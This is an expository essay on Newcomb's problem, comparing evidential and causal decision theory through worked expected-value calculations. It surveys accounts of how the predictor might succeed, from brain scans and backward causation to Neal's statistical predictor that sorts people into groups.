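# What it means to predict a choice in Newcomb's problem

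## Newcomb's problem and what its predictor is said to do

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when you are unsure of the outcome. You are presented with two boxes. One holds a thousand dollars, and the other is opaque and holds either a million dollars or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already tried to predict your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. You know all of this and have very good reason to think the prediction was correct, and nobody can change the contents now.

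The physicist William Newcomb, of the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, in an essay called "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", and philosophers have argued ever since about which choice is rational. Their shorthand for taking only the opaque box is one-boxing, and for taking both, two-boxing. In Nozick's essay both boxes were opaque, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out. Later writers made the thousand dollars visible, which changes nothing, since the chooser knows in either version that the money is there. The payoffs are these:

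| | Predictor expected one-boxing (million in the opaque box) | Predictor expected two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick originally described the predictor's track record but not its method. The predictor is a being, perhaps from a planet with more advanced science, that has often predicted your choices and has never, as far as you know, been wrong about them. It has also often been right about other people, many of them similar to you, who faced these same boxes. Five years later, Nozick restated the problem in a communication that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, in *Scientific American*. Nozick suggested there that the being might be a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of your brain to test a theory of human psychology, or that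 it might be God. These accounts of how the being could know what you will do have almost nothing in common, and Nozick let the reader choose between them.

Nozick ruled out influence running backwards in time, as the statistician Radford Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Neal adds that the predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future directly, and that the chooser has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Without that time, the chooser's deliberation might influence the prediction, and the puzzle would go away. Nozick also stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the chooser to decide by something like a coin toss. Neal finds this unmotivated and compares it to withholding the million from anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms.

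### The argument for each choice

The case for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. The predictor has almost certainly foreseen your choice, so you can expect to get a thousand dollars if you take both boxes and a million if you take only the opaque box.

The case for two-boxing starts from the fact that the contents of the boxes are already fixed when you choose. If the million is in the opaque box, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box brings $1,000,000. If the million isn't there, taking both brings $1,000 and taking only the opaque box brings nothing. Either way, you get $1,000 more by taking both. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every possible state of the world. Nozick thought it should make no difference to the problem if the back of the opaque box were transparent and somebody had been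 looking into it for a week.

Nozick explained that a two-boxer who follows this second argument fully expects to end up with only a thousand dollars and still thinks that taking both boxes is best. Many readers mistook the argument for an attempt to outwit the predictor.

People have never agreed on whether to take one box or two. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* with a solution, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured two, and 22 proposed cheating or rejected the set-up. Benford (2009), who wrote several papers with Newcomb, says in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* that Newcomb would have taken one box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. Nozick favoured two. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39 per cent chose two boxes and 31 per cent chose one.

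### Two theories and the point where they part

Each argument has a general theory behind it. On both theories, you should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the act's possible payoffs, each multiplied by a probability. The theories differ in which probability they use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each state given that you perform the act:

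V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability of each state whatever you do, so long as the act has no causal influence on the state:

U(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

Here the sum runs over the states s (million in the box, or box empty), u(a, s) is the payoff of act a in state s, and the probabilities are the chooser's own. On EDT, you should choose the act that would be the best news, and on CDT the act with the best expected effects. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains this contrast in terms of a population. The EDT quantity corresponds to the average payoff among the people who in fact perform the act, and the CDT quantity to the average payoff if some outside intervention made everyone perform it.

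Let R, the predictor's accuracy, be the probability that the prediction is right given the act chosen, and assume that it is the same for both acts. Let utility be proportional to money. With R = 0.9, EDT gives

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

and one-boxing wins easily. For CDT, write p for the probability that the million is in the box:

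U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(two boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out ahead by 1,000 for every value of p. The predictor's accuracy affects only the value of p. If R = 0.9, a chooser who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both should set p at 0.5, which makes one-boxing worth 500,000 and two-boxing worth 501,000. If she is 90 per cent sure that she will take both, p falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the values fall to 180,000 for one-boxing and 181,000 for two-boxing.

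How good must the predictor be before the theories disagree? One-boxing is better on EDT when

R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

which rearranges to 2,000,000R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin is enough. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two prizes, but not by much: Neal points out that if the large prize were only ten times the small one, any accuracy above 0.55 would do.

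Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right with probability 0.6, and he thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right. Neal doubts that people would behave this way, and the letters support him, since many of the one-boxers who wrote in had done the calculation and given 0.5005 as their cutoff. If modest accuracy is enough to create the conflict, the predictor might use quite ordinary ways of predicting people.

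### Evidence without influence

Nozick was once drawn to the rule that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. This rule would exclude the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem, which treats the contents of the box as fixed while you compare your options, even though whether the million is there is not probabilistically independent of your choice. He gave up the rule because of cases like the following.

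A man knows that his father is either S or T. S carried a gene that kills people in their mid-thirties and also inclines them towards scholarly life; T did not. All of S's children inherit the gene. The man would somewhat prefer being an academic to being a baseball player, but he reasons that becoming an academic would be a sign that S is his father and that he will die young, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career is evidence about whether he has the gene but does not affect whether he has it.

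The gene in this story is a common cause, an earlier factor that influences two later things and so correlates them, though neither influences the other. Statisticians call this confounding. Sjölander illustrates it with a story similar to Nozick's, in which a genetic lesion inclines people to smoke and also raises their risk of cancer. Newcomb's problem may well have the same causal structure. If the predictor examines your brain, the state of your brain at that moment influences both the prediction and your later choice.

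Nozick acknowledged that the parallel has limits. He admitted in 1969 that a preference for the academic life should be as good a sign of the gene as choosing it. A man who already knows his preference would then learn nothing more about the gene or his father from his choice. Decision theorists say in such a case that the preference screens off the choice from the gene. In 1974 Nozick also warned that one cannot settle a hard case just by producing a similar easy one, because whatever makes the hard case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently.

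### Two meanings of "usually right"

The calculation for EDT took accuracy to be a probability conditional on the act, which a predictor's overall track record may not establish. If 90 of every 100 people take both boxes, a predictor that always expects two-boxing, without examining anyone, is right about 90 people in 100 but wrong about everyone who takes one box. A predictor that examines the same 100 people and is right about nine in ten of those who take one box and nine in ten of those who take two has the same overall accuracy.

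| | Always expects two-boxing | Right nine times in ten for each act |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the 90 two-boxers | 90 | 81 |
| Right about the 10 one-boxers | 0 | 9 |
| Right overall | 90 | 90 |
| Chance of the million if you one-box | 0 | 0.9 |
| Chance of the million if you two-box | 0 | 0.1 |

The overall scores are identical. But the first predictor never puts a million dollars in anyone's box, and its prediction carries no information about the individual. With that predictor, EDT and CDT agree that you should take both boxes, because taking one gets you nothing and taking both gets you a thousand dollars.

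The philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out this gap in *Newcomb's many problems* (1975). According to Neal, Levi read "highly accurate" as a claim about the overall score and concluded that the problem has no determinate solution, because the overall score does not settle the probabilities that EDT needs. Neal answers that it is natural to require accuracy for each act, since this measures the predictor's skill, whereas the overall score also depends on how many people happen to be one-boxers. That seems the right way to state the problem, but it does not fully answer Levi's point, because Nozick's chooser has heard only that the predictor is nearly always right, and that could be true in either column of the table.

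The share of a predictor's one-boxing predictions that are correct is easily mistaken for its accuracy. The second predictor predicts one-boxing for 18 people, nine who one-box and nine who two-box. Its one-boxing predictions are therefore correct only half the time, even though it correctly predicts the choices of 90 per cent of one-boxers. The chooser in Newcomb's problem needs the 90 per cent figure, which is the probability of the prediction given the act.

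The chooser also needs the 0.9 figure to hold for her. Neal makes it a separate condition that nothing she knows about herself or the method of prediction may change her confidence that the prediction is right, given the act she chooses. If she has private reasons to think the predictor does badly with people like her, she cannot use 0.9 in the formula, whatever the predictor's record with everyone else.

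### What would have happened otherwise

The dispute is about counterfactuals as well as probabilities. A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be the case if something were otherwise. For example, a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty and leaves with a thousand dollars will say that she would have got nothing if she had taken only that box. *Two-boxing is irrational*, which defends one-boxing, argues that the whole case for two-boxing rests on a conditional of this kind. It claims that once a chooser thinks she will take both boxes, the only aim she can cite in her defence is to get more than she would if she took one, and it denies that this aim justifies her.

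Whether the two-boxer's counterfactual is true depends on how one reads it, and everyday counterfactuals have the same ambiguity. Suppose Ana's employer posts a roster every Monday. When it puts her on the early shift, her husband makes sandwiches that evening and she gets up at five on Tuesday. When it puts her on the late shift, as it did this week, he makes none and she sleeps until eight. "If Ana had got up at five, there would have been sandwiches in the fridge" sounds right, because she gets up at five only for an early shift. This is a backtracking counterfactual, one in which changing a later event requires changing earlier ones. But "If Ana had got up at five, she would have found no sandwiches" also sounds right, if one leaves Monday as it was and imagines that a barking dog woke her.

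The roster causes both the sandwiches and the early rising, which is enough to explain the connection between them. Someone can therefore accept the first sentence without believing that getting up on Tuesday produces sandwiches on Monday. That would be backward causation, in which a later event causes an earlier one, and a backtracking counterfactual does not by itself imply it.

In Sjölander's causal models, one works out what would have happened had someone acted differently by setting the act directly, deleting whatever normally determines it, and recalculating only what the act causally influences. On this reading, a different choice would not have changed Monday's prediction, so the two-boxer is right that one-boxing would have cost her a thousand dollars. On a backtracking reading of the same conditional, she is wrong, because had she taken one box, she would have been the sort of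 person who takes one box, the predictor would have noticed, and she would have found a million dollars. Philosophers disagree about when the backtracking reading is proper and whether it should ever guide a choice.

Nozick's description of the predictor leaves all of this open, so anyone who fills it in has to say how the prediction comes to match the choice, what the choice indicates about the prediction given everything else the chooser knows, and whether the prediction would have been different had the choice been different. If the predictor always expects two-boxing, its predictions match because most people two-box. The choice indicates nothing about the prediction, and a different choice would not have meant a different prediction, even if one backtracks, that is, reasons from a different choice to different earlier causes. If the predictor is the graduate student who measures brains,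 the prediction and the choice match because they have a common cause. The choice may then indicate a great deal about the prediction, and whether the prediction would have been different depends on whether one backtracks.

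## A predictor that detects the decision itself

The prediction may match the choice because the choice causes it. This would happen if the predictor were a seer who sees you choose tomorrow, or a time traveller who watches you choose, goes back a day and fills the opaque box to match. *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (Craig, 1987) quotes Nozick on the seer. Nozick wrote that the seer is no more likely to be wrong about you than someone watching you choose, so "there is no problem" and you take only the opaque box.

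CDT also favors one-boxing here. On CDT you hold fixed only what your act does not cause, and here your act causes the contents of the box, so the relevant probability is that the act would bring about a full box. If the seer is right nine times in ten about either act, the expected values are the same under CDT as under EDT, 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. Leslie (1991) saw no paradox in such a case, and the philosopher Huw Price remarks in the New Statesman (2025) that everyone would take one box if we could affect what the predictor did. The magazine's columnist adds that quantum mechanics is at least compatible with backward causation. Even if that is right, backward causation between particles would not show that a chooser can affect what a predictor did yesterday.

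A predictor could get the same result without backward causation by cheating. He always puts the million in the opaque box, but lets it drop through a hidden trapdoor if you reach for the thousand. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, objects that philosophers who bring in cheating have changed the problem, and he is right. But a real chooser could hardly rule out cheating. Let c be the chance that the predictor is such a cheat, and suppose that otherwise the contents are fixed. One-boxing gains about a million if he is a cheat and loses a thousand if he is not, so the difference in expected value is 1,000,000c − 1,000. A causal decision theorist should therefore take one box if she thinks the chance of a trick is above one in a thousand. Some people who feel drawn to one-boxing may not believe that the contents of the box are already fixed.

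Filling the box after you choose does not by itself undermine the argument for two-boxing. Nozick noticed that the predictor might make its prediction, let you choose, and only then put in the money on the basis of the prediction. If the prediction has been in a sealed envelope since Monday, and an assistant opens it and fills the box on Wednesday, after you have chosen, the argument is unaffected because your act still doesn't influence the contents.

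*Newcomb's problem*, an encyclopedia article, describes a variant that the philosopher Nick Bostrom built on this point. The predictor sometimes fills the box only after you have chosen, and you don't know whether it has acted yet. A second, equally reliable predictor tells you that either you will take both boxes and the first predictor will act after you, or you will take one box and it has already acted. A causal decision theorist who expects to take both boxes then has reason to take one, because her choice will still affect the contents. If she expects to take one, she has reason to take both.

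Craig argues that God can foresee your choice without backward causation. If you will take one box tomorrow, it is true today that you will, and God knows all truths. Your choice makes this true, but Craig says that is a semantic relation and nothing travels back in time. However, God also has to act on this knowledge by filling a box. If a million dollars is there because of what you will do tomorrow, a causal decision theorist can reasonably count that as influence, even if Craig calls it something else. If she doesn't, she must treat the contents as fixed and take both boxes, even though God cannot be wrong.

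### Mackie's survey of mechanisms

In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that every way of explaining the predictor's success would violate some part of the problem's intended specification. The choice must still be open when you make it, the predictor's success must extend to this very choice, and the choice must not affect the contents of the box. Mackie concluded that "no conceivable kind of situation" satisfies the whole specification.

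Mackie argued by elimination. The list below follows the one in *Newcomb's problem*, most of which comes from him.

| How the predictor succeeds | What you should do | What the intended problem loses |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the million through a trapdoor if you reach for the thousand | Take one box | The choice affects the contents |
| The choice influences the past | Take one box | The choice affects the contents |
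| Learns from your play in earlier rounds | Take one box | The choice affects later boxes |
| Reads your character without error, and you can shape your character beforehand | Become a one-boxer | The choice that matters comes earlier |
| Reads your character, but you can fool it | Look like a one-boxer, then take both | The predictor is unreliable about you |
| Hypnotises you into choosing as predicted | Nothing to decide | The choice is not open |
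| Has an infallible psychology | Nothing to decide | The choice is not open |
| Has been lucky | Take both boxes | The record is no guide to this choice |
| Uses hypnosis or psychology that a few people escape | Take both boxes | The method does not settle a free choice |

Mackie described how a player might fool the seer. The ideal player would start by intending to take one box, then change his mind at the last minute. In a repeated game, he would have to present himself as reformed each time, then give in again to the temptation to take both boxes.

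Mackie's argument by elimination works only if his list covers every possibility, and Neal reports that the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez was not convinced that it does. The rows about psychology are the most doubtful. Mackie called the question of what to do "idle" if your character already settles the answer, though he softened this for characters that settle it less rigidly. But suppose a friend is nearly certain that you will turn down a badly paid job in another city, because she knows how you weigh such things. Her prediction is good because it takes your weighing into account, so you would be foolish to skip the weighing just because she already knows the result.

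The same reply applies to a more general argument in *Against Newcomb*, a blog post by thiagovscoelho (2025), that nobody could rationally believe she was in Newcomb's problem. *Against Newcomb* argues that if some mechanism ties the prediction to the act and bypasses deliberation, there is nothing to decide, and that if deliberation can still change the act, the chooser cannot know in advance that the prediction will match. But a mechanism can also tie the prediction to the act through deliberation. The chooser can know that a predictor has been right about people who deliberated freely, and expect it to be right about her, before she knows what she will do.

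Neal answers Mackie with examples, such as a predictor that uses statistical patterns among groups of people. Such a predictor could be moderately accurate with present-day means, and that is enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices. Mackie's conclusion is more plausible for the case he was writing about, a seer who has been right about everybody.

### A story of apparent backward causation

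Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, tries to show that even an infallible predictor is physically possible. His story is set in a universe with classical, deterministic physics. On your birthday you find two boxes on the kitchen table. One holds a cheque for £1,000. The other looks empty but, according to a note, contains a cheque too small to see, for either a million pounds or nothing. You have one minute to take the £1,000 or leave it to burn. You suspect your younger sister is behind this, so you take both boxes, and the bank gives you nothing for the second cheque.

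Over the next year it emerges that the notes come from "dwarfs", creatures made of particles far smaller than any we can detect. They can measure our particles so precisely that they can always predict human behaviour 24 hours ahead, much as astronomers predict the motion of planets. They write the tiny cheque as soon as they have predicted your choice. They can also affect things on our scale by nudging our particles, but a nudge takes at least 24 hours and one minute to produce a visible effect, so they can never tell you their prediction before you act.

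Schmidt admits that the prediction and the choice have a common cause, the arrangement of particles a day earlier, but he denies that this settles whether the choice causes the prediction. In a deterministic universe any two events have an earlier state of the world as a common cause, so by this test nothing would ever cause anything. He gives two reasons for saying that the player influences the past. First, players leave the £1,000 *in order that* the million will be there, and a means to an end is normally among its causes. Second, he thinks players could be held responsible for past events. If the predictors were robots that killed a dwarf when they foresaw that the player would take the money, Schmidt thinks a court would convict a greedy player of causing the death, even though the dwarf died the day before. A dwarf technician could describe the same events by tracing particles, with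 no backward causation, but Schmidt thinks people in that universe would sensibly prefer the description in terms of choices.

He also shows that influence of this kind could not produce a paradox in which someone prevents her own birth. The influence reaches at most 24 hours back in going from our scale to the dwarfs' scale, and returning to our scale takes at least 24 hours and one minute, so every round trip ends after it began.

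The physics is ingenious, but the case for backward causation is weak. Two-boxers deny that leaving the £1,000 is a means to the million, so Schmidt cannot use that claim as a premise against them. In objecting to the common-cause test, he also overlooks a better one, which is to ask what would happen if something outside the normal course of events changed the act. If a stone is pushed off its path to a window, the window survives, even in a deterministic world. If some force missing from the dwarfs' data jerked the player's hand towards the £1,000, the tiny cheque would stay as it was. Slezak objects that Schmidt has described only an impression of backward causation, and Neal finds no backward causation in the ordinary sense. Neal adds that if the one-minute limit is essential, Schmidt's paper refutes itself, since he must have taken longer than a minute to write it.

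The same test separates backward causation from backtracking. If a stranger bursts in after the box has been filled and forces your hand onto both boxes, a seer will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. But if the predictor scanned your brain yesterday, found a one-boxer and knew nothing of the stranger, the million is still there. With the scan, it may also be true in the backtracking sense that if you had chosen both boxes, the opaque box would have been empty. A forum post, *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, explains that this looks like influence on the past because imagining a different choice in a deterministic world means imagining the universe taking a different path. Your choice does not alter the scan, so on CDT you have a reason to take one box with the seer but not with the brain scan.

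### Finding the decision before the chooser does

Some one-boxers accept that causes precede their effects but place the decision before the prediction. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn holds that in Newcomb's problem you have in effect already decided by then, even if you have never thought about the question. When you reflect, you discover what you were already committed to. That early decision causes both the prediction, which determines whether the money is in the box, and your later act of taking one box or two. CDT then recommends deciding on one box, without any backward causation. According to Spohn, a chooser is decided early enough "simply by being rational".

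Spohn places the decision early enough for the predictor to detect it, so that no later decision remains to be screened off from the prediction. If the predictor detected only an earlier inclination, a chooser who knows her own inclinations could take it into account, and the inclination would then screen off her act from the prediction. Spohn admits that it sounds strange to say that people have decided a question they have never considered, and calls this the one weak part of his account.

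Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to remove the strangeness by treating a decision as a process. In their version, a game-show oracle called Cassandra interviews the contestants beforehand and predicts their choices correctly 99 per cent of the time. Her success isn't luck, so she must be picking up signs of what each contestant will do. They argue that a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices cohere over time, so the interview and the final choice belong to one process, like the parts of a golf swing.

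Viger and colleagues think the two-boxer makes the same mistake as a golfer who stops her swing once she has hit the ball. The golfer has a sore shoulder and reasons that once the ball is in the air, the rest of the swing can only hurt her, so stopping is better whether she has hit the ball well or badly. The follow-through can't affect the ball, but she can't hit well without swinging in a way that ends in one. When she acts on her argument, she hits one bad shot after another.

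But the golfer's trouble begins before she hits the ball, because planning to stop spoils the part of the swing that matters. If she swings normally and feels a sudden pain after the ball has gone, she loses nothing on that shot by relaxing. The analogy therefore supports having the right plan at the interview, but it doesn't show that a contestant who finds a new argument afterwards gains anything by ignoring it. Viger and colleagues reply that Cassandra will also have seen the signs of a late change of heart, and that people who talk themselves into one-boxing in order to switch at the end will find the box empty. That makes switching very bad news. But they concede that the final choice neither puts the money in the box nor makes the player the type who struck Cassandra as a one-boxer. They say the choice "reveals her nature". Their case then rests on a backtracking counterfactual, which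 they openly endorse.

Viger and colleagues give two variants. In the first, a contestant falls ill and a friend whom Cassandra never interviewed takes her place. They agree that the friend should take both boxes, since nothing connects her choice with the prediction. In the second, lifting the lid on the $1,000 opens a trapdoor 99 per cent of the time and the million drops away. Lifting the lid then has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, against $1,000,000 for leaving it alone. They say this variant is much closer to the real problem than two-boxers think. The odds are the same, but here lifting the lid causes the loss, as in the cheat, so a causal decision theorist would leave it alone.

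Neal's main objection to Spohn and to Viger and colleagues is that people can reconsider. The chooser has ample time to think after the boxes are filled, and she may change her mind. Saying that she had decided all along stretches the word "decide". A lawyer who knows a juror well may foresee her verdict before the trial starts, but the juror hasn't reached it yet. Her character, which disposes her to respond to the evidence in a certain way, is a cause of her verdict. If the predictor detects only such a character, the prediction and the later choice have a common cause, and CDT recommends both boxes after all.

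### Committing early, or measuring late

The philosopher Simon Burgess kept the choice where Neal puts it and divided the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has all the information it will use. He argues that you should commit to one-boxing in the first stage, while you can still influence the prediction. Anyone who reaches the second stage uncommitted should take both boxes, but will almost certainly find the opaque one empty, because the money goes to those who committed in the first stage.

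Slezak accuses Burgess of trying to outwit the predictor by separating the commitment from the real choice. He argues that a reliable predictor would foresee any such ruse and would not base its prediction on the wrong brain state. Burgess replies that he recommends a sincere commitment, not a trick, and doesn't assume that second-stage thoughts are unpredictable. His advice leaves a difficulty that he compares to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. In that puzzle, somebody will pay you a fortune tonight for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not you then drink it. You have good reason to form the intention but, once you have the money, no reason to carry it out. Similarly, a person in Newcomb's problem who knows that in the second stage she will see no reason to keep her commitment may be unable to make it in the first. Nozick's chooser, however, is already in the second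 stage, where Burgess sides with CDT.

Slezak, at the other extreme, reduces the time between prediction and choice to almost nothing. Libet and colleagues (1983), in *Time of conscious intention to act in relation to onset of cerebral activity*, found that electrical activity in the brain starts building before people are aware of wanting to make a spontaneous movement. Slezak gives the lead as around 400 milliseconds, and Neal cites a later Slezak paper that puts it at 350 to 400. Slezak proposes connecting electrodes on the chooser's scalp to a computer, which would use the brain signal for her choice to put either a million dollars or nothing in the opaque box just before she consciously makes up her mind. He says this needs only existing techniques.

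He makes it sound easier than it is. Libet's subjects chose when to move, and a signal that a movement is coming doesn't necessarily show which of two boxes the hand will go to. Researchers also find the signal by averaging many recordings aligned to the moment of movement, and a signal that appears reliably in the average may still predict single movements badly.

Neal calls it ridiculous to leave less than half a second between prediction and choice, because all the chooser's serious thinking would then come before the prediction. If the detector worked, her thinking would produce the signal that determines whether the box is filled. She should therefore decide to take one box, on CDT as well as EDT, and she would have no time to reason her way out of that decision in the last 400 milliseconds. If the machine took its reading an hour earlier, she could reconsider, but it would no longer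 be detecting the decision.

Slezak himself concludes instead that the problem has no right answer because it contains a hidden self-reference, like the sentence "This sentence is false". He writes the chooser's plan as "I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts". Since the demon predicts whatever she chooses, she is trying to choose the opposite of what she chooses. That would be a paradox, but ordinary two-boxers have no such plan. They take both boxes whatever the prediction was, so a predictor can be right about them every time.

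### Two probability models

David Wolpert, of NASA, and Benford think the dispute comes from running two different games together. Write y for your choice and g for the prediction. The probability of any combination of the two can be factored in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

They call the player in the first game Fearful. The predictor sets P(g | y), its accuracy, and you set P(y), the probability that you choose each act. If the predictor is accurate, you do best by making one-boxing certain. They call the player in the second game Realist. The predictor sets only P(g), and you set P(y | g), which you can make the same whatever the prediction was. You then do best by taking both boxes. Each game has one correct answer, but they think Newcomb's problem doesn't specify which game you are playing.

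They prove that you can't play both. Suppose the predictor is right with probability α whichever act you choose, and let z be the probability that you take both boxes, strictly between 0 and 1. If the prediction was two-boxing, the odds that you take both are αz to (1 − α)(1 − z). If it was one-boxing, they are (1 − α)z to α(1 − z). Realist requires these odds to be equal, which means that α² = (1 − α)², so α = ½. With α = 0.9 and z = 0.5, the odds are nine to one after a prediction of two-boxing and one to nine after a prediction of one-boxing. So if the predictor is more accurate than a coin toss, your choice can't be independent of the prediction, as Realist requires, unless you are certain to choose one particular act.

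These formulas contain no time variable, so Wolpert and Benford infer that the order of events is irrelevant. The "prediction" could come after the choice, and the predictor could even watch you choose. Fearful would then worry that the predictor can see what he chooses, while Realist would believe he can hide his choice completely.

Neal objects that Realist's model leaves out the predictor's skill, the defining feature of the problem. If your choice is independent of the prediction, the predictor does no better than guessing. Two-boxers don't need to assume this independence. They can accept that the choice is excellent evidence about the prediction and deny that it has any effect on it. Wolpert and Benford say they don't need the notion of causation, but by assigning P(y) to you and P(g | y) to the predictor, they assume that you can change the prediction by changing your choice. They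 concede in a footnote that, in the language of causal models, Fearful's choice influences the prediction.

An example with a hundred people shows what the formulas leave out. In one version, a cheat watches each person choose through a dirty window, misreads one choice in ten, and then fills the box. In the other, a predictor detects each person's leaning the day before. Half the people lean each way, nobody knows her own leaning, and nine in ten end up following it. If fifty people take one box and fifty take both, the typical results are the same in both versions:

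| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expects one-boxing | 45 | 5 |
| Predictor expects two-boxing | 5 | 45 |

On EDT, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000 in either version. Now suppose that something makes all hundred people take one box. With the cheat, about ninety of them find a million dollars. With the predictor who detected their leanings, only fifty do, because making them take one box doesn't change the leanings they had. So on CDT, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000 with the cheat, but $500,000 and $501,000 with the other predictor. Wolpert and Benford are right that the probabilities don't show whether the choice or the prediction came first. But they also don't show what would happen if people acted differently, and the CDT values depend on that.

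## A predictor that sorts people into categories

A predictor can do better than chance without detecting anyone's decision or looking inside anyone's head. Graduate students in philosophy probably differ from other people in how much they like popcorn and how well they play backgammon, and it would be a strange coincidence if they took one box exactly as often as everyone else. Neal builds a predictor on this observation. It learns which groups tend to take one box, finds out which group you belong to, and predicts accordingly. Nothing in this method is science-fictional, although the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has used that word to describe Newcomb's problem even with 90 per cent accuracy.

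Ordinary facts about people define the groups. One of Neal's groups is people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 centimetres tall and have a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. These four attributes and their opposites sort everyone into 16 groups. An attribute can help the predictor even if it doesn't influence the choice. Height probably doesn't, but shorter people are more likely to be women, and women may choose differently from men. Twenty attributes would give more than a million groups, too many to study one by one, so the predictor would need a statistical model of how the attributes combine.

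The predictor has to know what share of the population belongs to each group and what proportion of each group would take one box. It can find the shares by sampling. The proportions are harder to get, because people don't always do with real money what they said they would do in an imaginary case. So Neal's predictor falsely tells a sample of people that they face a real Newcomb problem with some accuracy R, bribes others to pose as past participants who vouch for it, and watches what the sample does. If their choices are too hard to predict with accuracy R, it starts again with new people and a lower figure, and it can stop lying once it can achieve the accuracy it announces.

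Neal admits that there may be no such figure above 0.5005, the point past which EDT and CDT recommend different choices. People who are told "0.7" might behave in a way that allows only 0.65 accuracy, people who are told "0.65" in a way that allows only 0.6, and so on down to 0.5. He thinks this is unlikely. A less accurate predictor should tempt more people to take both boxes, but there is little reason to think it would make them less predictable.

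### Making the accuracy equal

In Neal's worked example there are two groups. The large one contains 80 per cent of the population, and 5 per cent of its members take one box. The small one contains the other 20 per cent, and 55 per cent of its members take one box. Out of 1,000 people, that gives:

| | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Take both boxes | 760 | 90 | 850 |

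The obvious method is to predict that each person will do what most of her group does. The predictor is then right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers, an accuracy of 0.733, and about 760 of the 850 two-boxers, an accuracy of 0.894. To make the two accuracies equal, it has to randomize. Write w for a group's share of the population, q for the proportion of its members who take one box, and p for the probability with which the predictor expects one-boxing from a member. The accuracies are

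R₁ = Σ pqw / Σ qw (for one-boxers)

R₂ = Σ (1 − p)(1 − q)w / Σ (1 − q)w (for two-boxers)

where the sums run over the groups, and the predictor picks values of p that make R₁ and R₂ equal. In the example it does best by predicting one-boxing for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9 per cent of the large group. It then catches five or six more one-boxers and misjudges about 105 more two-boxers, and both accuracies come to 0.770. The proportion of all predictions that are right drops from 87 to 77 per cent.

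To be equally accurate for both acts, a predictor may have to predict one-boxing for most members of a group in which most people take both boxes. Suppose that a tenth of the population belongs to a group in which 40 per cent take one box, and nobody outside it does. The predictor's accuracy is 0.941 for both acts if it predicts one-boxing for 94 per cent of the group and two-boxing for everyone else.

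The first example also shows where the one-boxers' winnings come from. The average payoffs, to the nearest thousand dollars, are these:

| | Those who take one box | Those who take both |
|---|---|---|
| Large group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Small group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Within each group, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers, because the predictor treats all members of a group alike. One-boxers do much better overall only because most of them belong to the small group, where the million is always in the box. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. One-boxers often ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" With this predictor, a two-boxer can reasonably answer that most two-boxers come from a group that seldom gets the million, whatever its members choose.

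What would have happened otherwise is also fairly clear. If a woman in the large group had taken one box instead of two, her birthplace and brain size would have been the same, and so would the prediction. The backtracking reading is less appealing here than with the brain scan, because it implies that if she had taken one box, she might well have been born on another continent. It sounds more natural when the groups reflect how people think, as philosophy courses may, but even then her choice doesn't affect which courses she took.

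### What the chooser must not know

EDT compares the figures in the bottom row of the table only if the chooser cannot tell which of the other rows applies to her. Written out, Neal's condition on what she may know is:

P(prediction right | one box, B) = P(prediction right | two boxes, B) = R

Here B is everything she knows that could be relevant. It includes private facts, such as that she hated her decision theory course, and the progress of her thinking, such as that she is starting to lean towards one box.

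The condition fails if she knows her group and how the predictor treats it. A member of the large group who knows both has a 13.9 per cent chance of finding the million whether she takes one box or both. Her group and its treatment screen off her choice from the prediction, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. The condition can also fail if people choose at random. Suppose half the population takes one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two halves apart. It will be right 80 per cent of the time, but someone who has just settled on 0.8 can deduce, before making the random choice, that the million is there.

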